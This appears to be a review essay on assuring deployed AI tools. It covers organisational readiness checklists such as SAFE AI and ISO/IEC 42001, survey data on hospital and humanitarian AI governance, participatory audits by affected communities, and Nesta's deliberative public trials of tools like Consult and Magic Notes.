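The six questions in the first section cover what the organisation already has in place. Three concern its position: whether it has an AI policy, whether the policy covers accountability to affected people, and whether anyone checks that information which automated systems may have shaped is reliable before it reaches a needs assessment. The other three concern actual use. The organisation should have an inventory of its AI systems, including AI features in software bought for other purposes. It should also have rules for staff and have tried to find out how they really use AI, including through personal accounts. The inventory matters most, because an organisation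 cannot assign responsibility for a system it does not know it has.

The second section has four questions on leadership. An organisation needs a senior leader who is accountable for AI decisions and, where a few people do many jobs, someone to take over when that leader is away. Its budget should cover the tools and other costs, such as training, insurance and model audits. The last question is whether existing arrangements, such as those for safeguarding, can be extended to AI.

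Ten questions cover rules and permissions. The rules should apply to every department and to staff members' own use of commercial tools. They should specify which data must never go into an AI system, separate routine uses from those that need approval, and distinguish levels of risk. Staff should know when they have to seek advice and where to report a problem. It should be clear who decides whether to proceed, redesign, pause or stop, and how to record the reasons.

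The fourth section has four questions about money: the cost of a data breach or misuse, sign-off for buying or expanding systems, the resources for a review or redesign if risks increase, and liability when AI outputs influence decisions about other people. The fifth section has nine questions about skills and training. They cover gaps in knowledge, whether staff understand social as well as technical risks, whether training suits each person's role and continues beyond a single course, and whether the organisation has considered AI literacy for crisis-affected people.

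The checklist is good on responsibility, training, rules on data and the power to stop the system. It has no questions about human review of outputs, complaints from affected people or contract terms, and it mentions monitoring only as a cost. SAFE AI deals with these elsewhere. McElhinney and colleagues expect organisations to secure a right to audit the deployed system, both during its life and after the contract ends, which is broader than the right in the American hospital guidance. They also want suppliers to give notice of model changes, and a human expert to evaluate outputs wherever the consequences of error are more than minor. But an organisation that used only the readiness checklist could answer yes to all 33 questions without having anyone to check whether its chatbot was quoting last year's rates.

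A deployer can also answer most of the questions by pointing to a document. The question on how staff really use AI is an exception, and an assessor could strengthen many of the others by putting them to staff directly. For example, the assessor could ask five members of staff whether they know the escalation path.

The checklist has no pass mark. An organisation with gaps can still use AI, but McElhinney and colleagues expect it to have a clear plan for closing them before it moves on. A later go/no-go matrix has ten questions but no rule for how many need a yes. The closest thing to a threshold is a separate list of six conditions. Any one of them should make an organisation pause, redesign or stop if it cannot fix the problem. They include having nobody clearly accountable, offering affected people no way to seek redress, and adopting AI mainly because of urgency, cost or donors' expectations.

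Under SAFE AI, an organisation answers questions about itself, and an independent audit function is only planned. McElhinney and colleagues nevertheless deny that it is a self-assessment, because the organisation does not write the standard. They also insist that the team that builds a system must not approve its deployment. Their description of the current framework as "the foundation for that assurance, not assurance itself" is more accurate than their denial.

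### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NHS AI Readiness Project

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires them to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and make sure staff are competent. They must also run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and reporting concerns. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

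An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas SAFE AI still has no outside examiner. Auditors first review the organisation's documents, then check whether staff follow them, and normally return each year. The weakness is that the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. If the council were certified, the auditor might well discover that nobody was responsible for updating the benefit rates, but only if the certificate covered the chatbot and the auditor happened to examine it.

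The NHS AI Readiness Project deals more directly with the decision about a particular tool. NHS England and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned it to help health and care organisations adopt AI safely. *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (Webb, 2026) describes two kinds of readiness. Decision-making readiness is the ability to make an informed choice about whether to adopt a technology, given its likely local benefits and harms. Implementation readiness is the ability to put the chosen technology into practice safely. A hospital could have one without the other, for example if its experts chose a good AI tool for drafting doctors' notes but its managers left the doctors no time to correct the drafts.

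For the first kind, the project has drafted a framework that sets five categories of harm (external, financial, operational, workforce and service outcomes) against five categories of control, including organisational structure, staff and monitoring. For the second, it has drafted a checklist that a provider uses to identify the harms a specific tool could cause, map them to its existing controls and fill the gaps. Because the checklist starts from the tool's harms, it is harder for a provider to pass on general good governance alone. Webb also counts failing to adopt a useful technology as a potential harm, which a checklist of safeguards can easily omit. In May 2026 the researchers were still validating both documents through a national survey and interviews.

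### How much capacity deployers have

Sphere, which publishes standards for humanitarian aid, surveyed humanitarian organisations about AI. Hale's *How can humanitarian organisations use AI safely?* reports that 51% of respondents said their organisation was using AI or exploring its use. Some 57% had received no training or guidance or knew of no organisational policy, and only 6% claimed to be highly familiar with the risks. The article describes events in November 2024 but gives neither the date of the survey nor the number of respondents, so these figures are a rough indication at most.

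A newer and larger survey had similar results. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) draws on 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries in January 2026. Three quarters of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, but only 23% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, up 1.5 percentage points from mid-2025. About a third had received training from their organisation. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably over-represents people interested in AI, and several respondents may work for the same organisation.

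Government bodies are more likely to have a general policy on AI than a policy for checking it. *AI governance in government*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, cites the national auditor's finding that of 56 public bodies using AI in 2023–24, 36 had governance policies for it and 15 had assurance policies.

The figures for hospitals are better, partly because the best survey covers predictive models, which hospitals have used for decades. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2024 survey to which 51% of US hospitals responded. The results below are for hospitals that used predictive AI.

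| Check on the hospital's own data, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The difference between the columns explains some confusion in the press. Healthcare Dive reported a study in which only 44% of hospitals tested their models for bias. Its data came from 2023, and Chang and colleagues give the same figure for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year. The apparent rise from 44% to 74% therefore comes mostly from a change of measure. The share rose to 57% on the stricter measure and barely changed on the looser one.

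The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its IT, usually the chief information officer. Even so, 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. An organisational assessor would count each "don't know" as a finding.

Assessors cannot tell how good a deployer's testing is just from its answer that it tests AI. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of executives at 27 US health systems. It found that 92% of the systems tested AI before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for doing so. The most common complaint was reliance on spreadsheets and other manual work. Because the sample is small, a different answer from one health system would change a percentage by almost four points.

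### Do these assessments favour large organisations?

Critics can object that organisational assessments reward whoever writes the most documents, which favours large organisations with staff to write them. The humanitarian survey partly supports this objection. Only 13% of respondents in local organisations reported an AI policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies, yet the local organisations had the most daily users. A six-person local charity may have no written escalation path because everyone sits in the same room.

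One reply is to scale requirements with risk. SAFE AI has three risk tiers, and the lowest requires much less work. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic checks for administrative tools. They also recommend using a hospital's existing safety and quality staff for these checks where possible.

The Joint Commission also tried to take small hospitals into account when it designed its voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, launched in June 2026. The programme certifies organisations, not individual AI products, according to the trade magazine 24x7. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that an early version was more prescriptive about who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body. The commission dropped that approach after considering small clinics, where the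 chief operating officer might also do maintenance. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. One early applicant proves little, but a large network is what one would expect if the objection were right.

Scaling requirements with risk answers only part of the objection, because small organisations can also use AI in high-risk ways. A small charity that uses AI to draft grant proposals can reasonably do less than a UN agency that uses it to decide who receives food. But if the charity also uses AI to decide who receives food, its mistakes can leave families just as hungry, so it needs the same safeguards as the agency and has far fewer staff to provide them. Looser rules also give an assessor less to check against, and a hospital that defines good governance for itself may define it badly.

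The American figures suggest that small deployers may gain more from shared services than from lighter requirements. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% of large ones tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 65% of small ones. The gap was much wider between hospitals in a multi-hospital system (76%) and independent hospitals (41%). Chang and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between the hospitals, but a likely explanation is that a small hospital in a larger group can use the group's analysts, contracts and test data. If so, funders of small charities could, for example, pay for one team to test tools and negotiate contracts for all of them.

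Assessors can reduce the bias towards paperwork by relying more on interviews and drills. The charity of six could probably show within ten minutes that everyone knows who can switch the system off, while a large agency with a 40-page policy might take longer.

### Do good assessments predict fewer failures?

SAFE AI, the NHS checklist and the Joint Commission's certificate are too new for anyone to have shown that organisations that do well in these assessments have fewer failures, though it would be reasonable to expect this. SAFE AI's readiness checklist also does not produce a score that researchers could compare with later events. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI governance in hospitals, found that shortages of money, time and trained staff were common barriers, but notes that the included studies do not establish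 that a lack of capacity causes the other gaps it identified.

Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to find out. Of the two councils with the same chatbot, the one that reads conversations every Monday would record the out-of-date rates within a week, while the other would record nothing for months. The better-prepared council would therefore appear to have more failures. A fairer study would have outside testers put the same questions to many councils' chatbots every week, and compare how long each wrong answer stayed online with the council's assessment result.

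## Audits carried out by users and affected communities

In a participatory audit, users or affected people choose what to test, run the tests or judge the results. The aim is to find problems that other assessments are likely to miss. For example, a technical auditor can measure how often a council's housing benefit chatbot gives wrong answers, and an organisational assessor can find out whether anyone at the council would notice, but neither is likely to learn that tenants are afraid to ask it about a partner who stays overnight. A participatory audit should produce a list of harms with evidence for each, whereas a deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a system.

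### How a participatory audit runs

An audit can only draw on the experience of the people it recruits. If the council advertised on its website, it would miss tenants who never go online, so it would do better to recruit through advice charities, housing offices and the phone line. Organisers often recruit only users. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how AI projects recruit participants, lists 24 papers that involved people who use a system to make decisions, but only 14 that involved the people those decisions are about. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of respondents said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people.

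Participants then need some training. PHAWM, a project involving seven British universities and 25 partner organisations (Di Campli San Vito, 2025), develops audits for people without a background in AI. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (2025) describes one of its products, a diagram that participants click through decision by decision instead of reading a long procedure. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on three PHAWM workshops about search results, which began with a practice audit of TikTok.

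Next, participants choose which harms to look for. Rezk and colleagues left this open and asked people, before they saw the system, to write down what mattered to them in search results. Organisers can instead supply a list of types of harm. A list helps people who do not know where to begin, but it makes them less likely to think of harms that are not on it.

Participants test the system in their own words and for their own purposes. A tenant could ask the chatbot about her partner staying with her, then ask again with one detail changed, such as the number of nights he stays. She could also write down the questions she would not dare to type, which a technical auditor would struggle to guess.

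For each problem, the participant records the exact question and answer, the date, what she was trying to do and why the answer could cause harm. Her purpose matters because a conversation can look successful to someone who does not know what she needed from it. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that links a ChatGPT conversation to the user's own account of what it was for and how it went. In two weeks, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. The students rated their satisfaction at 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet 23.1% of the conversations had failed at the task. Since the students chose which conversations to submit, we cannot infer from this how often ChatGPT fails in general.

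The group then compares its findings, repeats the tests and looks for patterns that no participant could see alone. It should also record disagreements. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that two members of the same demographic group can read the same answer differently. One person's view can also change, so someone who enjoys food recommendations based on her culture may later find them stereotyped.

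Finally, the organisers hand the findings to people who can act on them. For the chatbot, they would report a wrong answer to the software company, and people's fear of fraud investigators to the council's benefits manager. It helps to agree before the audit who will receive the findings and when they will reply.

WeAudit (2025), a system for auditing programs that generate images from text, supports most of this process. Its builders developed it with end users and AI practitioners. Users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on possible harms and report them, then discuss and verify the findings. In a later user study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and practitioners considered the reports actionable, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). Four of the eight people who wrote this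 summary also built WeAudit, and the practitioners' view that the reports were actionable does not show that any failures were fixed.

### What participants noticed and what they missed

In late 2025, Rezk and colleagues had 21 people spend two and a half hours searching a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matches keywords and a neural one that takes account of meaning. The researchers chose the participants from 32 people who had answered posters and emails on a university campus. For the search "famous doctor", the neural program scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant results come first, and the keyword program scored 0.09. Participants also preferred the neural program, but they noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European. The measure does not capture this, because a page about a famous male doctor is a relevant result.

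The participants' concerns fell into four groups: what people come to believe, who appears in the results, how companies build and control search engines, and effects on society such as political polarisation. They wanted to know where the articles came from and to have a way to contest a ranking. When the researchers gave them filters for rebalancing the results, one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

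In the last task, the researchers took an irrelevant biography that normally ranked 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol and moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. Participants knew that they were auditing the system and had only five results to check, but they accepted the list until facilitators had prompted them several times to look harder. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the neural program during earlier tasks. A technical auditor could have exposed the weakness by adding the words to a page and comparing its rank before and after.

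In Hawai'i, teachers are quickly adopting generative AI while working under a state mandate to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops on O'ahu in which 22 public school educators discussed cultural misrepresentation by AI and designed tools for auditing it. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians welcomed Captain Cook at first, that tensions grew and that his visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. The answer left out that he tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians. An auditor who checked the answer for false statements could easily have passed it.

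The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. General audit tools have similar features, but because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, these educators also wanted to trace a source's genealogy, which an ordinary citation would not show. Zhao and colleagues argue that users should audit as a community rather than in isolation, and that the community's values should shape the tools. The workshops are good evidence of what these teachers want, but the designs still need testing to see whether they help teachers catch more errors.

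*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at a European AI conference, where 16 queer participants with backgrounds in AI examined four hypothetical systems. These were a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a system that removes sexually explicit images, and an operation where workers label hateful content to train such systems. Each group of four had 30 minutes to classify harms as content, conduct, contact or contract and to trace them through the system's development.

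The group examining the advertising chatbot worried that a user who disclosed a gambling problem would receive casino promotions. Participants examining the image system thought the most important step was deciding what counts as "sexually explicit", and they asked whose norms the definition reflected. The group discussing the mental health chatbot found many faults with it, but also saw a strong argument that access to it might outweigh its harms for a young person who cannot safely see a supportive therapist.

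All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheets may have produced this agreement. One of the guiding questions was "Whose data is included?"

### Harms that people report unprompted

A workshop can include only a few dozen people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead studied existing posts on Reddit, a discussion website. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to filter 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 down to about 575,000 that it identified as concerning harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts and grouped their topics into a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an existing one.

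The result covers the main risks on experts' lists and divides some of them, such as privacy violations, into more specific kinds. It also includes harms as they emerge. Over the 18 months, people increasingly described privacy and security breaches by AI agents, employers adopting AI prematurely, and grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. Experts could miss this grief because safety testers examine what a companion says while it is running, and the grief begins after the company switches it off.

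The count is less reliable than the list. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. Only 70% of the flagged posts concerned harm from AI. The model caught 97% of the relevant posts in this sample, which implies that it missed one. But the full collection contained about nine times as many unflagged posts as flagged ones. If one in 50 of those unflagged posts was relevant, the model could have missed about 100,000 posts and caught only about 80% of all the relevant ones. This estimate is very weak because it rests on a single missed post.

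Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. And people can post only about harms they have noticed.

### Would experts have found the same harms?

The workshops do not establish that affected people find harms that experts miss, which is a reason researchers often give for participatory audits. Rezk and colleagues did not run an expert audit alongside theirs. They also showed participants a search for "chemist" that returned little diversity of gender or ethnicity, so participants' later remarks about European men were not entirely spontaneous. Pranav and colleagues say that without a non-participatory comparison they can show only that their participants found harms consistent with published research. An expert who knew that research might have found them too. Rowe and colleagues compare their results with experts' taxonomies, but an expert who examined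 a particular AI companion might notice harms that a general taxonomy omits.

A better test would give tenants and experts the same chatbot, access and amount of time, and keep the two groups apart. Judges who did not know which group had reported each harm would merge duplicates, check that the harm could really happen and rate how serious it was. Suppose the experts found 30 harms and the tenants 20, with 10 on both lists. The tenants would have added 10 harms, but a second team of experts might have added as many, so the study would need such a team for comparison.

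The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. The tenants found 10 of the 30 harms the experts found, or one third. If they also found one third of all the harms, there are 60 in total, 20 of which neither group found. This calculation assumes that tenants are equally likely to find a harm whether or not the experts found it. If the groups tend to notice different things, as advocates of participation expect, the true total is lower.

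Existing studies offer only partial comparisons. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which a fictional chatbot goes wrong, had eight experts classify the failure in each, and then surveyed 960 Americans. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with the developer, such as the improper data collection behind a chatbot that reproduces long passages of a paywalled news article. Given a concrete situation, they did name a wide variety of risks. But the study measured whether participants recognised the failures the experts had classified, so it was not designed to find out what the experts had overlooked.

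Diagrams and worksheets may help people see these hidden causes. Rezk and colleagues gave participants a simple diagram of a search engine's parts, and many asked where the articles came from and what rules ranked them. The queer participants, using their worksheets, also traced harms back to data. But the queer participants worked in or near AI, and most of the people in the search workshops were students or professionals, so a diagram may help other groups less.

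*Anticipating Impacts* (2023) comes closer to comparing what different groups find on their own. Groups with different roles in relation to generative AI wrote scenarios about how it could harm the news. They foresaw different impacts, which the study attributes to those roles. The scenarios also included causes that a list of risks would omit, such as financial pressure that leads journalists to adopt a harmful tool. They do not show which group's predictions were better.

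Lay people consider harms to others as well as to themselves. In *Particip-AI* (2024), participants chose possible uses of AI and described how each could cause harm. When they considered misuse, they most often mentioned social and psychological effects such as manipulation and misinformation (35.3%), followed by economic effects (32.5%). But when they considered a system that worked badly, they mentioned financial trouble (20.7%) about twice as often as damage to the economy (9.8%).

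*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) examined how much each extra lay assessor adds. For each of 745 algorithms used by US government bodies, five online workers rated the effects on society and explained their ratings. More workers raised more topics, including privacy and bias, but the gain began to level off within the five. Barnett and Diakopoulos also had to discard about a third of the explanations they collected because they were inadequate. The workers came from a general online platform and were not chosen because an algorithm had affected them. Five claimants with different family and work histories might keep identifying new harms for longer.

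Even a large group of claimants will probably miss some harms. Suppose the chatbot answers wrongly for 4% of tenants with irregular pay and 2% of other tenants. If each group asks it 100 questions, the tenants with irregular pay have more than a one in four chance of getting no more wrong answers than the others. Participants also need to know the benefit rules to recognise an error, so their time is better spent on harms that depend on their circumstances.

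### The burden on participants

Most participants in these studies were people researchers could easily reach, such as students, campus volunteers and conference delegates. The people a bad system could harm most may have the least time to audit it. Cha warns that relying on a few supposedly representative people can hide disagreement within a community and sideline its less powerful members.

Payment for participants varies widely. Rezk and colleagues paid £40 in cash for two and a half hours, or £16 an hour. The students who tested MonitrLLM for two weeks entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, worth an average of about $11.50 each. Before paying tenants, the council would have to check that the payment would not reduce their benefits.

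The work can also be distressing. Park and colleagues note that auditors may see harmful content and sometimes have to invent harmful scenarios. In the workshop on queer communities, participants worried that workers who label homophobic and transphobic posts all day face a more concentrated form of the hostility they already meet elsewhere. Community members who audit a system for hatred against their own group are exposed to some of the same hostility.

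People who take part can also lose privacy. Cha argues that if a system has to learn from marginalised users what harms them, those users have to do more work and give up more information to get what others already have. This problem is acute for the tenant who is afraid of investigators, because to explain her fear she has to reveal that her partner stays overnight. The council would need an independent organisation to run the audit and remove identifying details before passing on the findings. In Hawai'i, the information at risk belongs to a whole community. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies could use Indigenous cultural material to train AI without returning any benefit.

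### Helping participants find more and report it better

Giving people stories to discuss is one way to broaden a narrow list of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with a group given only stories and a group that also discussed them interactively. In the control group, 79% of the harms people named were worse health, loss of services or benefits, or privacy violations.

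The study measured the variety of harms people named using Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each category's share of the harms. Entropy is higher when people name more categories and spread their answers more evenly among them. It was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 with stories alone and 3.70 with stories and discussion. These values correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common categories, out of a possible 17. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence that technology makes easier. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate, so someone still has to test which of the harms occur.

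Another remedy is to have AI agents help participants. Park and colleagues had 71 people audit a conversational shopping assistant with and without such help. One agent suggested scenarios, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With the agents' help, the share of attempts that made the shopping assistant fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of approaches. The suggested scenarios could also spare participants some of the work of inventing harmful ones.

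But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and many auditors accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change. This is a serious drawback in a participatory audit, which depends on the participants' own judgement. If a tenant accepts an agent's view that an answer is harmless, the report presents a model's opinion as hers. The agent could still suggest questions and tidy up the report, but it would be safer to ask for the tenant's judgement before showing her the agent's.

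Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners about what they need from such reports. The practitioners expected to have to evaluate and maintain the auditing agents. They also wanted to know which parts of the system the auditors had covered, how the auditors had produced each failure, and whether the same steps would still produce it after a repair. Workshop findings often do not provide this information. An engineer cannot rerun a finding such as "political polarisation", and Pranav and colleagues concede that auditing types of system instead of actual products made their findings less specific and harder to act on. Experts may be able to turn a vague concern into a precise test.

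Acting on a finding does not always require an engineer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tool for finding misleading answers could also help teachers develop their students' critical thinking. If tenants are too frightened to ask the chatbot about a partner, the council can keep the phone line open past noon.

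## Trials in which the public judged specific AI tools

Between November 2024 and October 2025, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked 305 people to judge three AI tools. One estimates earthquake damage from satellite images, one sorts replies to government consultations, and one writes up social workers' meetings. Nesta used deliberative polling. Participants answered questions, watched short films about each tool, discussed in small groups whether organisations should use it and on what conditions, and then answered more questions. They did not use the tools themselves.

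### The AI Safety Label and the Antakya trial

Nesta began work on an AI Safety Label for humanitarian organisations in August 2024. Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* lists the label's three parts: a technical review, an assessment of the organisation's capability and feedback from the community. As Hale describes the plan, technical assessors would test qualities such as the tool's accuracy, bias and speed. Organisational assessors would check matters such as whether staff had the right training and whether the organisation took enough care over cybersecurity. Community members would judge whether the tool was acceptable where they lived. An organisation with the label could show donors that its use of the tool exceeded "a reasonable safety threshold".

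In November 2024, Nesta and its partners tested the community-input part in Antakya, a city in southern Türkiye where earthquakes in 2023 had reportedly destroyed more than 80% of buildings. The Red Cross had developed a tool, Automated Damage Assessment, that identifies damaged buildings in satellite images. The tool could be faster and safer than sending people to survey the ruins, but if it underestimates the damage in one district, aid may go elsewhere. A local facilitator held two workshops with 24 residents, who watched animations about the tool, its limitations and possible safeguards, questioned an expert, discussed what they had learned and answered polls.

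Of these residents, 92% were positive about using the tool in future disasters in their area. One pointed out that a large earthquake affects people so deeply that their own assessments may be less accurate, and many of Antakya's responders had been through the disaster themselves. Nesta concludes that people compare an AI tool with the present service, not with a perfect version of the technology. Hale still sees a good reason to hold AI to a higher standard, because people can be held accountable for their mistakes, while it may be hard to establish who is responsible for an AI system's.

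The safeguards residents most wanted were staff training and continuous monitoring of the tool's effects. Both depend more on the relief organisation than on the software, so they belong in the organisational assessment, which Nesta did not test in Antakya. But its partner Sphere asked humanitarian workers at a forum in Antalya that month whether such an assessment was feasible. According to Hale, the session confirmed that few organisations had the capacity to make good decisions about AI. This is a reason to assess them, but it might also make them reluctant to volunteer.

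Nesta then made a prototype label for the tool's use in southern Türkiye. The label summarised the residents' views on risks and safeguards, gave a recommendation on whether to use the tool, and recorded the results of a technical evaluation. The Red Cross had evaluated its own tool, so the residents' views were the only evidence on the label that did not come from the developer.

The humanitarian workers Nesta spoke to agreed that communities should have a say. But they did not think their organisations would adopt the label unless donors strongly endorsed it or large agencies did so first. Nesta decided to extend the idea to the British public sector.

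### The AI Social Readiness process

The British version, which Nesta calls the AI Social Readiness process, begins with a technical assessment in which an independent expert reviews a tool against seven risks: inaccuracy, unfair outcomes, loss of privacy, lack of explainability, manipulation, environmental harm and declining performance over time. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the developer supplies the information for this review, such as performance figures or pilot results. The expert does not test the tool. Nesta uses the assessment to write scripts for short videos, which its team, an AI expert and the developer check for accuracy and balance.

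The public sessions last about 210 minutes, including two breaks. Participants first answer questions about their background and attitudes to AI, then learn about AI in general, the public service concerned and the tool. Next, they weigh the tool's benefits and risks, choose up to three safeguards and answer some of the opening questions again. Each session includes nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes. Nesta pays each person £70 for an online session or £90 for one in person.

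Nesta combines the answers from all the groups into an AI Social Readiness Advisory Label, which gives the results of five standard questions, recommendations and the main themes of the discussions. A longer report includes the developer's reply. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* says that officials should use the label alongside technical evaluations and compliance checks when deciding whether to buy or deploy a tool.

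A label applies only to the tool as participants saw it. Nesta asks for a new assessment if the developer removes the step in which a person approves the output, or extends the tool from summarising to recommending or deciding. It also asks for one if a technical change worsens accuracy, bias, privacy, environmental impact or vulnerability to manipulation. This last condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because the developer has to measure the tool's performance after each update to know whether it has worsened, and Nesta's reports don't name anyone else who would check.

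### What participants thought of Consult and Magic Notes

Consult is a tool from the Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the UK government. It finds themes in the public's replies to government consultations and assigns each reply to one or more themes. Officials can edit the results. Magic Notes, made by the social enterprise Beam, records and transcribes social workers' meetings, then drafts a summary for the social worker to correct.

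The Consult figures below come from the July 2025 report and its web version, Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* The Magic Notes figures are from Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*

| | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 27 May to 13 June | 22 September to 5 October |
| Members of the public | 144 in 18 groups | 101 in 13 groups |
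| Satisfied with the current service | 27% | 13% |
| Positive about the tool's use | 60% (18% negative) | 83% (10% negative) |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% (34% not) | 72% (15% not) |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 45% (29% disagreed) | 74% (11% disagreed) |
| Trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, before and after | 34%, then 45% | 46%, then 58% (includes service users) |

Participants liked that Consult had a narrow task and made no decisions, but doubted that it could understand sarcasm, slang or strong emotion. More than three quarters remained concerned about people manipulating the model, even after hearing what the incubator planned to do about it. Participants also found the incubator's plans on environmental impact unconvincing, and many groups were uneasy that the government was relying on a model from an American company. When participants chose safeguards,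 85% picked human oversight.

Although only 42% of participants were comfortable with Consult's risks, 60% were positive about the tool. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Nesta asked whether people felt positive at the end, after they had discussed safeguards, and many were surprised to learn that not all of these were mandatory. Some of the 60% may therefore have been judging a tool with safeguards that nobody had promised.

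For Magic Notes, Nesta also held five groups with 36 people who were receiving social care, of whom 75% were positive. The public worried most about inaccuracy. Participants expected the tool to struggle with strong accents and feared that busy social workers would stop checking its summaries. One asked, if social workers are so overworked that they need the tool, "are they actually going to check the notes?" Some thought it unsuitable for meetings with abuse victims, and many groups asked how children, people who do not speak or very vulnerable older people could consent.

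### Nesta's case for the method

Nesta argues that AI in public services needs public support and does not yet have it. In an Opinium poll of 2,050 adults commissioned by Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly; 52% wanted the public to be consulted before AI is introduced, while 20% would leave the decision to experts. Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that runs the process, argues in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* that the "social license" for AI is missing, and that fear can turn into practical criticism once people know what a particular tool does.

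The sessions support the claim about practical criticism. Participants went beyond approving or rejecting Magic Notes and asked for random spot checks by managers, repeated training, a procedure for people who refuse consent and a role for service users in testing. An ordinary opinion poll would produce few suggestions like these. The residents of Antakya, one of whom had only a primary education, were able to discuss a technical subject after a few short animations. This weakens the common objection that such decisions are too complex for the people they affect.

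Nesta also claims that the process builds trust, which fits less easily with assurance. The UK government's goal of "justified trust" requires people to trust a good tool more and a bad tool less. A process that raised trust in every tool would be useful for public relations but would not help officials decide which tools to buy. Nesta could test for this by putting a tool with known, serious faults through the same process and seeing whether participants' confidence fell. Two British tools have been assessed so far and both received approval, so it is too early to tell whether the process can produce an unfavourable label.

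The reports' wording adds to this doubt, because both say the ratings suggest "overall public satisfaction" that the tool would improve the service. That is fair for Magic Notes but generous for Consult, since fewer than half of participants were comfortable with its risks. The British version of the AI Safety Label has no threshold that a tool must exceed, unlike the original plan.

### What happened to the organisational assessment

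The British trials seem to have given organisations advice instead of assessing them. The Magic Notes report advises councils to introduce spot checks, train staff when Beam adds features, write procedures for people who refuse consent, monitor the effects on service users and encourage staff to report mistakes. An organisational assessor would look for much the same things, but Nesta did not examine whether any council was doing them.

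The change had a practical reason. An assessment of Automated Damage Assessment in one region concerned a particular relief organisation, whereas more than 100 councils were piloting Magic Notes, and Nesta could not have inspected them all. Nesta also openly acknowledges the need for other evidence alongside the label. CDAC Network, one of its partners on the AI Safety Label, later worked on organisational assessment separately in SAFE AI.

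Even with the change, the ratings may not apply to every council that uses the tool. Some 89% of the public chose human oversight of Magic Notes as a safeguard, and many found the tool acceptable because social workers check its summaries. If a council's social workers stop checking, the council is no longer using the tool on the terms that participants accepted. This might not trigger a reassessment, because Nesta's conditions for one concern changes to the product and its workflow, and Beam might not know that one council had stopped checking.

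According to a public record published in December 2025, Newcastle City Council requires staff to review every transcript before copying anything into a case file. The council also promises regular audits, and says staff will switch to pen and paper if someone objects to being recorded. An assessor could have asked to see the audits, and planted errors in transcripts to test whether staff caught them.

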